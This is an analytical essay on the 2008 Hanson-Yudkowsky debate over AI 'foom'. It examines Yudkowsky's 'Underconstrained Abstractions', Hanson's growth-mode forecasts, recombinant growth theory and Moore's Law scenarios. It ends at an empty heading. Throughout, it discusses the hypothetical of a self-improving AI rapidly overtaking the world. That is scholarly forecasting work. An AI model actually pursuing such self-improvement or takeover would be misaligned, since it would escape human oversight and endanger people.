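# Yudkowsky's "Underconstrained Abstractions" (2008) and Hanson's Replies

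## The 2008 debate and Hanson's growth-mode forecast

Eliezer Yudkowsky published the blog post "Underconstrained Abstractions" on 4 December 2008, during a long public argument with the economist Robin Hanson about how machine intelligence would arrive. They disagreed above all about whether a single AI could improve itself so fast that it overtook the rest of the world. Both wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias and answered each other there in posts and comments. Hanson (2011), in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, dated the exchange from June to December 2008. The posts later appeared as a book, Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

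Hanson had trained in physics and spent nine years as a computer researcher before he became an economist at George Mason University. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He worked on "Friendly AI", roughly the problem of building a machine whose goals and behavior would be good for people.

The post is about forecasting method. The day before, Hanson had set out a rule that forecasts about unfamiliar things should rest on concepts that have already worked on familiar ones. Yudkowsky answered that past data usually fit several concepts at once. Each man's own forecast relied on his position.

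### Two kinds of explosion

Yudkowsky expected a hard takeoff, or "foom", in which an AI would rise very quickly from modest ability to far beyond human ability by working on itself. Evolution built human brains and human brains built science, but science has hardly changed the brain. An AI that could redesign itself would use its abilities to improve those same abilities. Yudkowsky compared this to a wheelbarrow whose speed is proportional to the distance it has already covered, so that the distance grows exponentially instead of linearly. He also noted that the brains of human ancestors grew fivefold over about five million years, whereas a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. He credited the mathematician I. J. Good with the underlying idea.

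Hanson doubted that so much could happen inside one project. He opened the November round with an imaginary firm, UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools, use them to improve the same tools again, and keep the gains to itself until it can "take over the world". He then described a similar real case. Douglas Engelbart, best known for inventing the computer mouse, proposed in 1962 to use computers for such a loop, and in 1968 his team demonstrated hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that a good tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He asked why, if investors should doubt UberTool, anyone should believe the same story about an AI.

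In *Setting The Stage*, Hanson (2008) wrote that he thought he and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would probably appear within a century, that its impact and risk would be almost unprecedented, and that some people should already be working on how to make it friendly. They differed modestly over the route, with Hanson expecting emulations (computer copies of particular human brains) to come first and Yudkowsky expecting programmers to write an AI directly. Their large disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would change, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. In the comments, Yudkowsky gave a figure of over 70%, but for a vaguer event, something "key" happening within the next century. The two never settled on one proposition and bet on it.

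### The growth-mode forecast

Hanson expected major change, forecasting that the world economy might soon double every few weeks.

The forecast rests on the idea of a growth mode, a long period in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady rate. In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson (2008) counted perhaps four past transitions to a faster mode, which he called "singularities": animal brains, humans, farming and industry. His IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*, also from June 2008, gives the doubling times for farming and industry. The figures for brains and hunting in the table below come from an older, more technical paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998).

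| Growth mode | Began (years ago) | Doubling time | Speed-up over previous mode | Doublings within the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | about 600 million | about 34 million years | – | 16 |
| Hunting | about 2 million | about 230,000 years | about 150 times | 9 |
| Farming | about 10,000 | about 900 years | about 250 times | 7 |
| Industry | about 200 | about 15 years | about 60 times | 10 by 2008 |
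| Next mode (forecast) | – | a week to a month | 60 to 250 times | – |

The first row measures the size of the largest animal brains, while the later rows measure human population or economic output, so the series is less uniform than it looks. Hanson warned that the evidence is more speculative for earlier periods.

Hanson got the forecast by assuming that the next transition would resemble the earlier ones. If each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings, the industrial mode is already overdue to end. If it lasts sixteen doublings, as the brain mode did, the change comes by about 2075. He estimated the new doubling time by applying an earlier speed-up to the present rate. Dividing the present doubling time of fifteen years by 250 gives about three weeks, and dividing it by 60 gives about three months, but Hanson's magazine article states a range of a week to a month.

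The shorter range probably goes back to the technical paper. Hanson took 54 estimates of world output over two million years, most of them from the economic historian Brad De Long, and fitted exponential curves to them in two ways. The first was a plain sum of four exponentials. The second joined three exponentials with a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution:

C(x, y, a) = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

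x and y are the outputs of the old and new modes, and a sets how abruptly one gives way to the other. If a = 1, the formula is an ordinary sum, while if a is very large, the total follows whichever mode is bigger and the switch is sudden. The best fit gave a = 2.4 for the arrival of farming, a sharp change, and a = 0.094 for industry, a very gradual one. On this reading, the industrial transition is still under way, and the 15-year doubling time that economists observe is still falling toward an underlying 6.3 years. Applying the three earlier speed-ups to 6.3 years gives a doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks for the next mode.

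Hanson preferred this second model, though it fit the data only slightly better than the plain sum. Its average error was 1.7%, against 1.8% for the sum, with the same number of free parameters. Their forecasts differed much more. The plain sum gave a next doubling time of anything from about two and a half weeks to four years. Hanson also tested both models by fitting them only to data up to 1900 and checking how much growth they predicted by 2000. The economy actually grew by a factor of 37, and the plain sum predicted 35. The preferred model, despite its sharper forecast of the future, predicted only 22, mainly because it put the industrial transition too late. Others interpret similar historical data without separate growth modes. The data in AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* suggest a growth rate that rises with the size of the economy.

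Hanson supported the curves with an economic argument. Even a dramatic improvement in one sector does little for the whole economy, because each sector is a small part of it. Human labour is the exception, since wages account for about two thirds of income in rich countries. Machines able to do most human mental work would remove the shortage of labour. Manufacturers could make them far faster than parents and schools can raise and train people, and the cost of computing was already falling faster than the economy was growing. In the opening of his IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson "expected" a break larger than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. On his blog, he called that opening a bit too bold and printed his last draft, which had said only that such a break "may" follow.

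In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson argued that the next transition would bring moderate inequality, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world," because the advantage of going first had shrunk with each transition. He suggested three causes. Fewer generations now fit into one doubling time, so a leader has less time to pull away before others find similar innovations. People have become better at sharing information, so a new insight can spread without its holders displacing everyone else. Economies also depend on one another more. Britain, for example, began the industrial revolution but gained little on the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe as a whole gained a great deal on outsiders. Hanson admitted that the first cause depends on generation times staying as they are. This weakens the argument, because machines that copy themselves would change generation times.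 He thought the other two causes were more robust.

Yudkowsky and Hanson debated this point onstage in 2011. The motion, as Hanson recorded it, was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists had of theirs.

### Trends and their causes

Hanson called his forecast an outside view, a term he took from Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. An outside view is based on the record of similar cases, whereas an inside view is based on examining the case at hand and imagining how it will unfold. Hanson argued that people trust the inside view too much because they forget how quickly errors accumulate in a chain of imagined details.

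Yudkowsky accepted this for some problems. In "The Weak Inside View", posted on 18 November, he divided forecasting problems into three kinds. When every part behaves in a precisely predictable way, as with the first moon rocket, engineers can calculate an outcome nobody has seen before. He called this the strong inside view. When a problem belongs to a group of causally similar problems and people tend to be too optimistic, the outside view works better. But for "new things under the Sun", where the causes have changed, he thought the outside view failed too, because people would only argue about which past cases counted as similar. That left the weak inside view, in which the forecaster pictures the causes at work and draws loose, qualitative conclusions, and only on questions where the support strongly favors one side.

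Yudkowsky's example was Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In 2008 he would not have bet against somebody who extended the line to 2015. But he did not trust it past the arrival of superintelligence, because the trend had been produced by human engineers who all thought at the same speed. If better minds running a million times faster replaced them, he thought progress ought to speed up, but he would not say by how much, or even whether the curve would still be exponential. He had similar doubts about Hanson's series of growth modes. He asked why the transitions had happened, why they had resembled each other, and whether the same causes were still operating. He noted that house prices had risen for a long time and then fallen without any great change in the nature of real estate, and he asked how surprised Hanson would be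 if the next growth mode failed to follow the pattern.

Hanson replied that he gave a probability of between 1/4 and 1/2 to the series of growth modes "not continuing roughly as it has". A failure would therefore carry only one or two bits of surprise for him (an event of probability 1/2 carries one bit, and an event of probability 1/4 carries two). Yudkowsky was attacking a projection that Hanson already thought might well fail, and even a complete success would not have answered Hanson's argument about sharing and interdependence.

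Hanson also denied that he was merely extrapolating a trend. Commenting on *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, an earlier post by Yudkowsky, he said he had first listed a pattern and then interpreted it through deeper causes, and that Yudkowsky kept treating all of this as surface similarity. In the later post *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky gave the name "reference class tennis" to disputes in which each side picks the set of past cases that suits it. One blogger had classed belief in a coming singularity with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had a success rate of zero, while Hanson classed the event itself with the great jumps in growth. In a comment on that post, Hanson again objected that his case had always contained much more than a projection from three jumps, and said the key issue was how well grounded each side's abstractions were.

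### Where abstractions come from

Hanson had by then preferred the word "abstraction" for some time. An abstraction is a concept or model that groups different things together, so that what is known about some of them helps to predict the others. In "Abstraction, Not Analogy" (19 November) Hanson explained it with a hammer. Working out how hard a hammer hits requires its length, the mass of its head and how much energy it loses in the recoil. Judging it as a wall decoration requires its texture and colour. Comparing a hammer to a mask by colour is therefore superficial for somebody packing a tool kit but deep for somebody decorating a room, and an abstraction should be judged by whether it suits the purpose. For the arrival of machine minds Hanson chose the abstractions of economists who study innovation and growth, and in those terms humans, farming and industry looked alike in the ways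 that mattered.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Whence Your Abstractions?*, replied the next day that Hanson's conclusion depended mostly on his choice of grouping. He thought that to put a self-improving AI under the same word, "singularity", as the rise of farming was "very nearly to finish" the thesis, and he asked how Hanson had drawn the boundary. In his example, one can predict that Socrates will die of hemlock because other people who drank it died, or one can predict it from his biochemistry and the known behaviour of organic molecules, without ever having seen a poisoning. Both predictions use abstractions, but the second rests on an account of causes, and Yudkowsky thought that some such account had to lie behind any decision to class farming with AI. A reader complained that the example was loaded, since the first line of reasoning sounds like a child's and the second like a graduate's.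 The complaint has some force, because the biochemical prediction is better only if the forecaster knows the biochemistry, and nobody in 2008 had comparable knowledge of a self-improving AI.

Hanson defended his use of growth economics by pointing to its track record. He described Yudkowsky's scenario as a sudden speed-up of growth caused by a wider feedback channel, in a system whose capacity depends mainly on its knowledge. Growth economists had concepts for such systems, and thousands of researchers had "vetted" them over decades, by which he meant testing them against data and rival abstractions. Yudkowsky's abstractions, built around "optimization", had no such history. Hanson had argued in *Setting The Stage* that Yudkowsky had developed them himself and few other analysts had adopted them, so Yudkowsky had to show why they justified the conclusion.

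### "Test Near, Apply Far"

On 3 December Hanson turned this preference into a general rule. "Test Near, Apply Far" begins with prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. Companies often asked him whether such markets could forecast the distant future. He said they could, but that the distant future was a poor topic for settling doubts about the method. He preferred to test it on topics with many similar forecasts over a short time and other forecasting methods for comparison.

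Hanson gave another example from astronomy. If somebody explains the vast voids in the distant universe by proposing a new kind of matter that fills them, we should ask where that matter might turn up nearby, or how a laboratory might make some. Until the theory has been tested on local data, nobody should have much confidence in applying it to the voids. Similarly, Hanson said that a theory of how Newton and Einstein made their leaps should also apply to ordinary flashes of insight, because there are too few such geniuses to test it on.

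Hanson's reason for the rule was that abstractions are very easy to invent. He wrote that there are "a bazillion possible abstractions we could apply to the world", and that being able to divide the world up in some way does not show that the division is useful. Finding the good abstractions takes a lot of data, which exist only for things close at hand, so people dealing with something remote have little choice but to use what has worked nearby. "Far is just the wrong place to try new things," he wrote. The post does not mention AI, but it followed two weeks of argument over whose abstractions had been vetted, and it clearly applied to that dispute.

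One reader objected that physics had often done the opposite, since Newton and Einstein could at first test their theories more easily on distant bodies than on nearby things. The objection is fair against the word "near", but perhaps less so against the rule, because Hanson was really asking for plentiful data, and astronomers had many observations of the distant planets.

Yudkowsky asked how Hanson would have handled the arrival of human intelligence "using only abstractions that could have been tested before human intelligence showed up". He called this a way of testing Hanson's abstraction about abstractions, since the rule is itself a general claim about forecasting and can be tried on a large historical event. He also asked whether anyone following Hanson's advice could have foreseen that autumn's financial crisis well enough to make money from it, as some people had.

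Hanson replied to the first question that it was very hard to say what other evidence would have been "near" to hypothetical creatures who knew the Earth's history before humans, and that some of them "may well not have had enough to do a decent job". He thus granted that a forecaster could follow the rule and still miss the most important event in the record. This was consistent with the rule, which was only that vetted concepts are the better bet when knowledge is limited. To refute the rule, Yudkowsky would have had to show that the same creatures would have done better with new, untested concepts.

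## The post's argument and its three examples

Yudkowsky opened "Underconstrained Abstractions" by quoting the end of Hanson's "Test Near, Apply Far", from the day before. He wrote that he understood the reaction but was not sure "we can really get away with that". He accepted checking concepts against history and said he did it himself when he could. He had claimed that natural selection did not run into diminishing returns on brain size, which anyone can try to check by comparing animals with large and small brains. He had also claimed that it would be hard for AI programs to share what they had learned, and he pointed out that the programs of 2008 shared very little. But he regarded this kind of checking as one trick among many and thought it often failed to pick out a single concept.

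### How the past can fit several concepts

Yudkowsky called the difficulty underconstraint. The available data fit more than one abstraction, so the fit does not show which is right. A line of probability theory makes this exact. If A and B are two models and D is the historical record, then

P(A|D) / P(B|D) = [P(D|A) / P(D|B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The first factor on the right compares how well the two models predicted the record. If they did equally well, the factor equals 1, and studying the record should not change how much someone favours A over B.

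A commenter asked why this was a problem, since a forecaster who can't tell which model is right can weight each by its probability and average the forecasts. The forecaster can do that, but has to use something other than the record to set the relative weights of models that fit it equally well. The choice of weights was the real disagreement between Hanson, who trusted vetted models, and Yudkowsky, who trusted his own account of causes.

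Yudkowsky thought the problem grew worse with distance from "highly regular things like atoms", as with economies and industries, which result from many factors. One reason, which he did not spell out, is that many of these factors have grown at the same time for as long as anyone has kept records, so a forecaster can name almost any of them as the cause and fit the data fairly well.

A forecaster whose concept fits past events well must still decide how to apply it to the future, and there may be more than one way. Yudkowsky complained that futurists describe the past events that support their abstractions "in great gory detail" and then "just assume a single application forward".

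Yudkowsky admitted that he could have argued the same way, by staking his whole case on the jump from ape to human intelligence and telling readers to look at how steep the slope was. That story would have been easier to reduce to a slogan, and he could have presented it as verified history because human evolution has already happened. He preferred a longer list of reasons why growth might suddenly jump, not all of which had to be true.

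Yudkowsky does not argue in the post that a hard takeoff will happen. His reasoning doesn't favor one either, since it implies that the past cannot single out his concepts any more than it can Hanson's. He ends by asking, without answering, what other tricks a forecaster might use.

### New ideas from old ones

The longest example comes from economics. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, posted in November, Yudkowsky (2008) had written that economists did not seem to study where new knowledge comes from, and he invited them to correct him. A commenter pointed to the literature on endogenous growth, in which productivity gains arise inside the model, for instance from research or practice. Hanson recommended a paper by the economist Martin Weitzman and a 2006 extension of it, probably *Endogenous Recombinant Growth* (Tsur and Zemel, 2006). Yudkowsky retracted the claim and replied, "Reading now."

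Ten days later he criticised the "seminal literature" without naming a paper. He almost certainly meant Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, which models new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as an agricultural research station crosses existing plants to get new varieties. In the post's version, researchers who have N ideas and combine them three at a time can try

N! / (3! (N − 3)!)

combinations. With 100 ideas that makes 161,700, and with 200 ideas it makes 1,313,400. Now suppose that researchers have time to explore only 1,000 combinations a year. If the combinations are equally good on average, output is the same in both cases, although one economy has eight times as many to choose from. Combining ideas in pairs would give 4,950 and 19,900 possibilities, and again researchers would explore 1,000. Weitzman did in fact work with pairs, according to the essay *Taking a stab at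 some psychohistory*, so Yudkowsky may have misremembered or had another version in mind. Growth figures could not have told him which was right.

He concluded that the theory uses only the proposition that there are more ideas than people to exploit them, so a test of the theory can support only that proposition. In his view, economists should state it as an assumption and leave out the formula.

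Yudkowsky was fair on this central point. Weitzman's own main theme was that growth is limited less by people's ability to generate ideas than by their ability to process them into usable form. Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, later made the same observation as Yudkowsky in *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2021), writing that the combinatorics "plays essentially no formal role" in Weitzman's growth rate. Jones found this disappointing and puzzling.

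The formula does matter early on, however. Nineteen ideas yield only 969 combinations of three, so a young economy in the example above would run short of combinations before it ran short of explorers. Weitzman remarked in passing that a long period of slow growth followed by an explosion seems to match the history of innovation. Many other theories also produce that pattern, which helps Yudkowsky's case.

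Some of his other criticisms were weaker. He described the theory as an economist's attempt to solve the whole problem of AI "in five seconds or less", and said that anyone who tried to build an AI on it would soon see how useless it was. But Weitzman wanted a rule for how an economy's stock of knowledge grows, and such a rule can be useful without describing how anybody thinks. Yudkowsky also wrote that his friends in venture capital would laugh at the notion of an unlimited supply of really good ideas. Weitzman claimed only an abundance of *potential* ideas, most of which might be worthless. According to Jones, the economist George Akerlof raised this possibility at an early seminar on these calculations, asking whether most of the combinations weren't like chicken ice cream.

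Yudkowsky suggested that a bell curve or a power law would describe the quality of ideas more realistically. He had invited correction if he was underestimating the literature, and on this point he was, because Samuel Kortum had published such a model in 1997. As Jones explains it, each new idea is a random draw from a distribution of quality, and the economy uses the best one found so far. Suppose the number of draws grows exponentially because the number of researchers does. If quality follows a power law, productivity also grows exponentially. If the distribution has a thin tail, so that extremely good ideas are much rarer, the best of K draws improves only with the logarithm of K, and productivity grows linearly.

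Jones got exponential growth back by returning to combinations. N ingredients can make 2ᴺ recipes, since a recipe can include or leave out each ingredient. The logarithm of 2ᴺ is proportional to N, so the best recipe improves as fast as the number of ingredients grows, even with a thin tail.

Kortum's theory and Jones's can therefore both account for steady exponential growth, so growth figures alone can't show which is right. Jones looked instead at the yearly flow of valuable new ideas. If Kortum is right, this flow should stay constant, at say 40,000 in 1915, 1950 and 1985, because each idea brings a proportional improvement. In Jones's model each idea is small, so the flow has to rise exponentially. Patents and academic publications have risen sharply, which favours Jones's model if a patent or paper today represents about as much of a valuable idea as one did a century ago. This suggests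 that a different kind of data can sometimes resolve underconstraint. Jones's test is also roughly the sort of vetting Hanson had in mind, though it came 24 years after Kortum's paper.

Yudkowsky complained that economists did not even use the formula "going forward", but they might have to in a forecast about AI. Suppose machines let an economy with 200 ideas explore a million combinations a year instead of 1,000. If ideas combine in pairs, the economy would explore all 19,900 combinations in about a week. If they combine in threes, exploring them all would take nearly sixteen months. Both figures leave out the further combinations that new ideas would allow. Two models that were indistinguishable when exploration was slow would then give quite different forecasts, which is arguably a better case of underconstraint than the one Yudkowsky made.

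### Three readings of Moore's Law

Moore's Law raises the same issue more directly. Yudkowsky offered three accounts of what the steady growth in computing power depends on:

- **Calendar time.** Chips improve as the years pass, or in his words as a function of "how far the planets have spun in their orbits".
- **Investment.** Spending on factories and research has risen exponentially, and faster than computing power, so each improvement costs more than the last.
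- **Thinking.** Chips improve as human researchers apply their minds to them, the account he had already favoured in "The Weak Inside View".

All three accounts fit the past, in which years passed, budgets grew and researchers kept thinking at the same human speed. Yudkowsky granted that the thinking account was hard to verify, since nobody has watched a chimpanzee try to do chip research. But he asked whether progress would have followed the same timetable if the researchers had been running on the latest chips for the past fifty years. He thought assuming so was even sillier than using a financial model that can't show what happens if real estate prices fall.

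One reader recalled an example from the economist Steven Landsburg. In American football, records of what teams do on third down are a poor guide to what they would do if the rules abolished fourth down. The records are accurate, but they come from games where teams knew they had another try.

The post contains no numbers for this case, but simple ones show how far the accounts diverge. Suppose that computing power doubles every two years and that researchers then begin to run on the newest chips. If only the calendar matters, the doubling time stays at two years. If thinking is what matters, the first doubling takes two years, after which the researchers think twice as fast and need only one year for the next, then six months, and so on:

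2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4

All later doublings would happen within four years, however many there were. If the researchers upgraded continuously instead of once per doubling, the limit would come sooner, after about 2.9 years.

This assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thought, and the investment explanation gives a reason to doubt that. If each doubling requires g times as much research effort as the one before, and the number of researchers stays fixed while their speed doubles each time, then each doubling takes g/2 times as long as the last. These times add up to 2 / (1 − g/2) years if g is less than 2, and have no finite sum if g is 2 or more.

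| Effort needed for each doubling, compared with the last | First three doubling times (years) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 2, 1, 0.5 | Limit after 4 years |
| 15% more | 2, 1.15, 0.66 | Limit after 4.7 years |
| 50% more | 2, 1.5, 1.13 | Limit after 8 years |
| Twice as much | 2, 2, 2 | Steady growth |
| Three times as much | 2, 3, 4.5 | Growth slows down |

Every row is compatible with chips having doubled every two years in the past, provided the research workforce grew enough to supply the extra effort. The rows' outcomes differ only when the workforce stops growing and starts to speed up. The question in the title of *Are ideas getting harder to find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) therefore matters a great deal. A modest rise in difficulty would postpone the limit by months or a few years, while a doubling of effort at every step would remove it.

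Yudkowsky's wording of the investment account points to the bottom of the table. If spending has grown with "an even higher exponent" than computing power, it has more than doubled each time computing power doubled. If all that spending was research effort, faster researchers on a flat budget would fall further and further behind. But much of the money went to factories, whose cost doesn't measure how much thought went into the chip.

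The main weakness of the four-year sum is that it treats research as nothing but thinking. Research also requires building factories, running experiments and waiting for results, and faster thinking does not speed up physical processes such as heating a furnace. Suppose this work takes half a year of each two-year doubling and cannot be shortened. The doubling times would then be 2, 1.25 and 0.875 years, and would eventually approach six months. Growth would become four times as fast and then hold steady again. Physical limits would also stop the series at some point, since transistors cannot keep shrinking forever.

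That half-year of waiting matters to the larger dispute. In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", a post of 3 December that Hanson and Yudkowsky include in their book, Yudkowsky insisted that handing research to computers "should not just be a faster doubling time". Hanson expected a faster doubling time, and the thinking account also produces one once some part of the work cannot speed up. Yudkowsky would have had to argue that an AI could find ways around such delays.

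He again declined to put a number on the speed-up. In "Hard Takeoff", the day before that, he had cited the many bottlenecks, windfalls and insights along the way as his reason.

### Moravec's forecast

Yudkowsky's example of the problem of carrying a concept forward was the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. He said that Moravec had spent a lot of time on how much computing power the brain seems to use, but much less on whether an AI would need the same amount, or whether the first supercomputer that powerful was the right way to date AI's arrival. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that by Moravec's calculations "we were supposed to have AI around now", and that Moravec had even underestimated how powerful supercomputers would be by then.

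Moravec's figure was ten trillion (10¹³) calculations a second. Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he began with the retina, whose detection of edges and motion he could compare with similar steps in computer vision. He estimated that the retina performed about a billion operations a second, and scaled this up to the whole brain by the number of neurons. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he put the total at ten thousand times the power of a Cray 2, then one of the world's leading supercomputers.

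Yudkowsky was right that supercomputers had advanced faster than *Mind Children* had forecast. The book projected that a $10 million supercomputer would reach ten trillion operations per second before 2010. Several machines had passed that level by the early 2000s, and in 2004 Virginia Tech did so with 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million.

He seems to have been wrong about the date for AI. A commenter objected that page 68 of the book has the heading "Human equivalence in 40 years", which means about 2028. A description of the book on a Social Science Research Council site also says Moravec expected human equivalence within forty years. The book projected ten trillion operations in a supercomputer before 2010 and in a $1,000 personal computer by 2030, and the heading matches the personal computer date. The commenter explained that few employers would choose a ten-million-dollar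 machine when a human worker costs far less.

Moravec made the same argument himself a decade later. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he asked why anyone would use a twenty-million-dollar computer to develop one "ersatz-human" when millions of inexpensive real humans were available, and argued that AI research would have to wait for cheaper machines.

Yudkowsky (2021) kept to his version in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, where he wrote an imaginary dialogue in which Moravec projects strong AI for "2010 or thereabouts". Readers objected again. One reply was that Moravec might have revised his argument by 1998, after watching ten more years pass. That is possible in principle, but the heading and both prices were already in the 1988 book. Moravec also recalled that by the mid-1980s, before the book was published, even an AI supercomputer had seemed unlikely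 to him. He had been more hopeful in the late 1970s, when he thought an effort on the scale of the weapons laboratories could produce a big enough machine in about twenty years.

The example still shows that the same estimate and trend can yield dates twenty years apart, depending on which computer the forecaster has in mind. But it is a poor example of overlooking that choice, because Moravec noticed it and chose the cheap computer for a reason he could defend.

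Yudkowsky's other question, whether an AI would need as much computing power as a brain, raises a more serious problem for Moravec's forecast. Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power rose from a trillion operations a second in 1974 to ten trillion in *Mind Children* and a hundred trillion in his later book *Robot*. If computing power doubles every two years, each tenfold increase delays the predicted date by more than six years. Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought in the 1970s that existing computers were powerful enough for AI. He joked that the field still needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. Nobody could predict from computer prices when such people would appear.

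## Hanson's replies in the comments and in "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans"

Hanson answered the post in the comments. On the same day he published "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans", a short post responding to the argument in Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff*.

In his first comment, Hanson asked what Yudkowsky wanted to conclude from his criticism of growth theory. He asked whether Yudkowsky thought the whole field was useless as a source of abstractions because one influential model had some unrealistic parts and an indirect connection to data, or was claiming only that his own abstractions were just as good.

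Yudkowsky accepted neither conclusion. He said endogenous growth might well be a fine theory, but he objected to using it for a new purpose. A standard growth model could work for a human economy that spends the usual fraction of its money on research. But predicting what happens when research becomes far cheaper requires knowing how the supply of ideas scales, which economists had never needed to find out for their own work. This is a good reason to trust growth theory less when the subject is AI, but not to trust Yudkowsky's concepts more, since they were at least as far from anything tested.

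He also told Hanson to ask how tightly the data constrained his own abstractions and whether another reasonable abstraction would fit equally well. Hanson never quite answered this, and pointed again to the decades of vetting behind growth theory. That vetting is evidence that the models work well for the purposes economists use them for, but it can't show which of them would still hold after a change that nobody has yet observed.

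Hanson also complained that Yudkowsky kept saying "verify", a very high standard, when Hanson had asked people only to "vet and validate". He was right about the wording, but the correction doesn't help him much, because if several models can pass a test, an easier test would distinguish between them even less.

### Brain size

Hanson applied his standard to Yudkowsky's claim that natural selection had not run into diminishing returns on brain size. He asked whether this finding was already in the literature. If it was new, he said, it seemed publishable, though journals would want more analysis.

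Yudkowsky knew of no literature. His evidence was that a human brain is only four times as large as a chimpanzee's, "not a thousand times as large", and has mostly the same architecture. He added that selection on brain-related genes had been stronger in the human line, but nowhere near a thousand times stronger. He thought this was enough evidence for his purposes, but Hanson thought it was far from enough.

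Hanson had the better argument here. Diminishing returns means that each addition to the brain adds less intelligence than the one before, so testing for it requires measuring intelligence as well as brain size. Brain size and brain design also changed together. If intelligence rose only with the square root of size, returns would diminish steeply. A brain four times as large would then be twice as intelligent, and better design could account for the rest of the gap. Yudkowsky's comparison doesn't rule this out, so his own example is underconstrained. Another commenter, drawing on the book *The Red Queen*, pointed out that stone tools had twice gone about a million years without changing while brains were growing, which also makes it hard to treat size as a measure of ability.

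Yudkowsky later conceded much of the point, writing in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that the fourfold difference "tells us very little" because most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees is almost certainly in the algorithms. He then made a better argument. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same work on 19%, and further thinking brought little benefit, selection would favour a smaller brain, freeing energy for other uses. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so larger brains and better thinking must both have kept bringing enough benefit to justify the energy they used. He admitted that very little can be inferred from this about how quickly the returns fell. It is still evidence against the view that every step up in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware.

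### Hanson's model of machine labour

Yudkowsky then asked Hanson whether Moore's Law would have continued on the same schedule if the computers of 1970 could already run a human-equivalent researcher in real time. He also asked whether hundreds of researchers had vetted whatever abstraction Hanson would use to answer.

If computer speed doubled every two years, the machines of 2008 would be about 520,000 times as fast as those of 1970. A researcher running on a 2008 machine would do a year of thinking in about a minute.

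Hanson replied that he had already tried something like this in his paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (1998), which added machine workers to a very simple endogenous growth model to see what happened to Moore's Law. He called it "an early and crude attempt", but found the approach promising. Yudkowsky read the paper and objected that it treated Moore's Law as exogenous (set outside the model) and never mentioned minds faster than human ones.

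The main model starts from a standard production formula:

Y = A L^α K^β M^γ

Y is output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including factories and education. Hanson treated labour as the sum of human labour, H, and machine labour, U, so L = H + U. In the model, investors build no machine workers while computers are expensive. Once prices fall far enough that machine workers are worth their cost, investors build as many as the economy can use.

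The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. Hanson chose 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for other capital and 0.02 for computers. Because they add up to less than 1, doubling every input less than doubles output. He wrote that he assumed this "to avoid super-exponential growth", so the main model's steady growth is partly assumed and cannot count as a finding against Yudkowsky.

The growth rate g of the economy is then

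g = (a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

where a is the growth of general technology, h is the growth of the human population and p is the rate at which computer prices fall. Hanson took 1% for a, 1.5% for h and a halving of prices every two years, which makes p about 35% a year. Before machine labour, the formula gives 4.3% growth a year and a doubling time of 16 years. When machines take over all human jobs, the 0.25 that belonged to human labour moves to computers, so α becomes 0 and γ becomes 0.27. The top of the fraction grows fivefold and the bottom shrinks by about half. Growth rises to 45% a year, and the economy doubles every 18 months.

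Technology is exogenous in all of this, as the abstract states, but a short section of the paper includes a variation that makes it endogenous. In it, technology improves with practice, which economists call learning by doing. General technology rises with all the output produced so far, and computer prices fall with all the computing done so far. Hanson set the strength of these effects so that the model reproduced the same 16-year doubling time, 1% technology growth and halving of computer prices. The results below are for different values of the exponent that remains with human labour. Some of them come from putting Hanson's numbers into his formulas.

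| Exponent left to human labour | Doubling time, exogenous technology | Doubling time, learning by doing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (no machine labour) | 16 years | 16 years |
| 0.241 | 14 years | 13 months |
| 0.24 | about 14 years | none: growth keeps accelerating |
| 0.05 | 27 months | none: growth keeps accelerating |
| 0 (machines do every job) | 18 months | none: growth keeps accelerating |

When the model includes learning by doing, steady growth ends after machines have taken over only 4% of labour's role. The model is this sensitive because Hanson needed a very strong learning effect to match the historical fall in computer prices, and that effect makes computers about nine times as important.

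Hanson was right that the paper included an endogenous model, which Yudkowsky overlooked or ignored. But Yudkowsky was right that the main model was exogenous and that neither model included faster minds. The main model assumes an answer to the question about 1970, because its computer prices halve every two years no matter who does the research. In the endogenous model, Moore's Law can speed up, but only because the economy makes and uses more computers.

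The table is also a very clear case of underconstraint, since two standard models fit the same past data and predict very different futures. Hanson chose exogenous growth "to remain conservative", which is reasonable for an economist who wants colleagues to take a strange topic seriously, but it isn't evidence that the slower forecast is correct.

But even the accelerating version gives little support to a local takeoff. Hanson assumed competitive markets in which any investor can buy machine workers at the going price, so the whole economy accelerates together.

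### What counts as vetted

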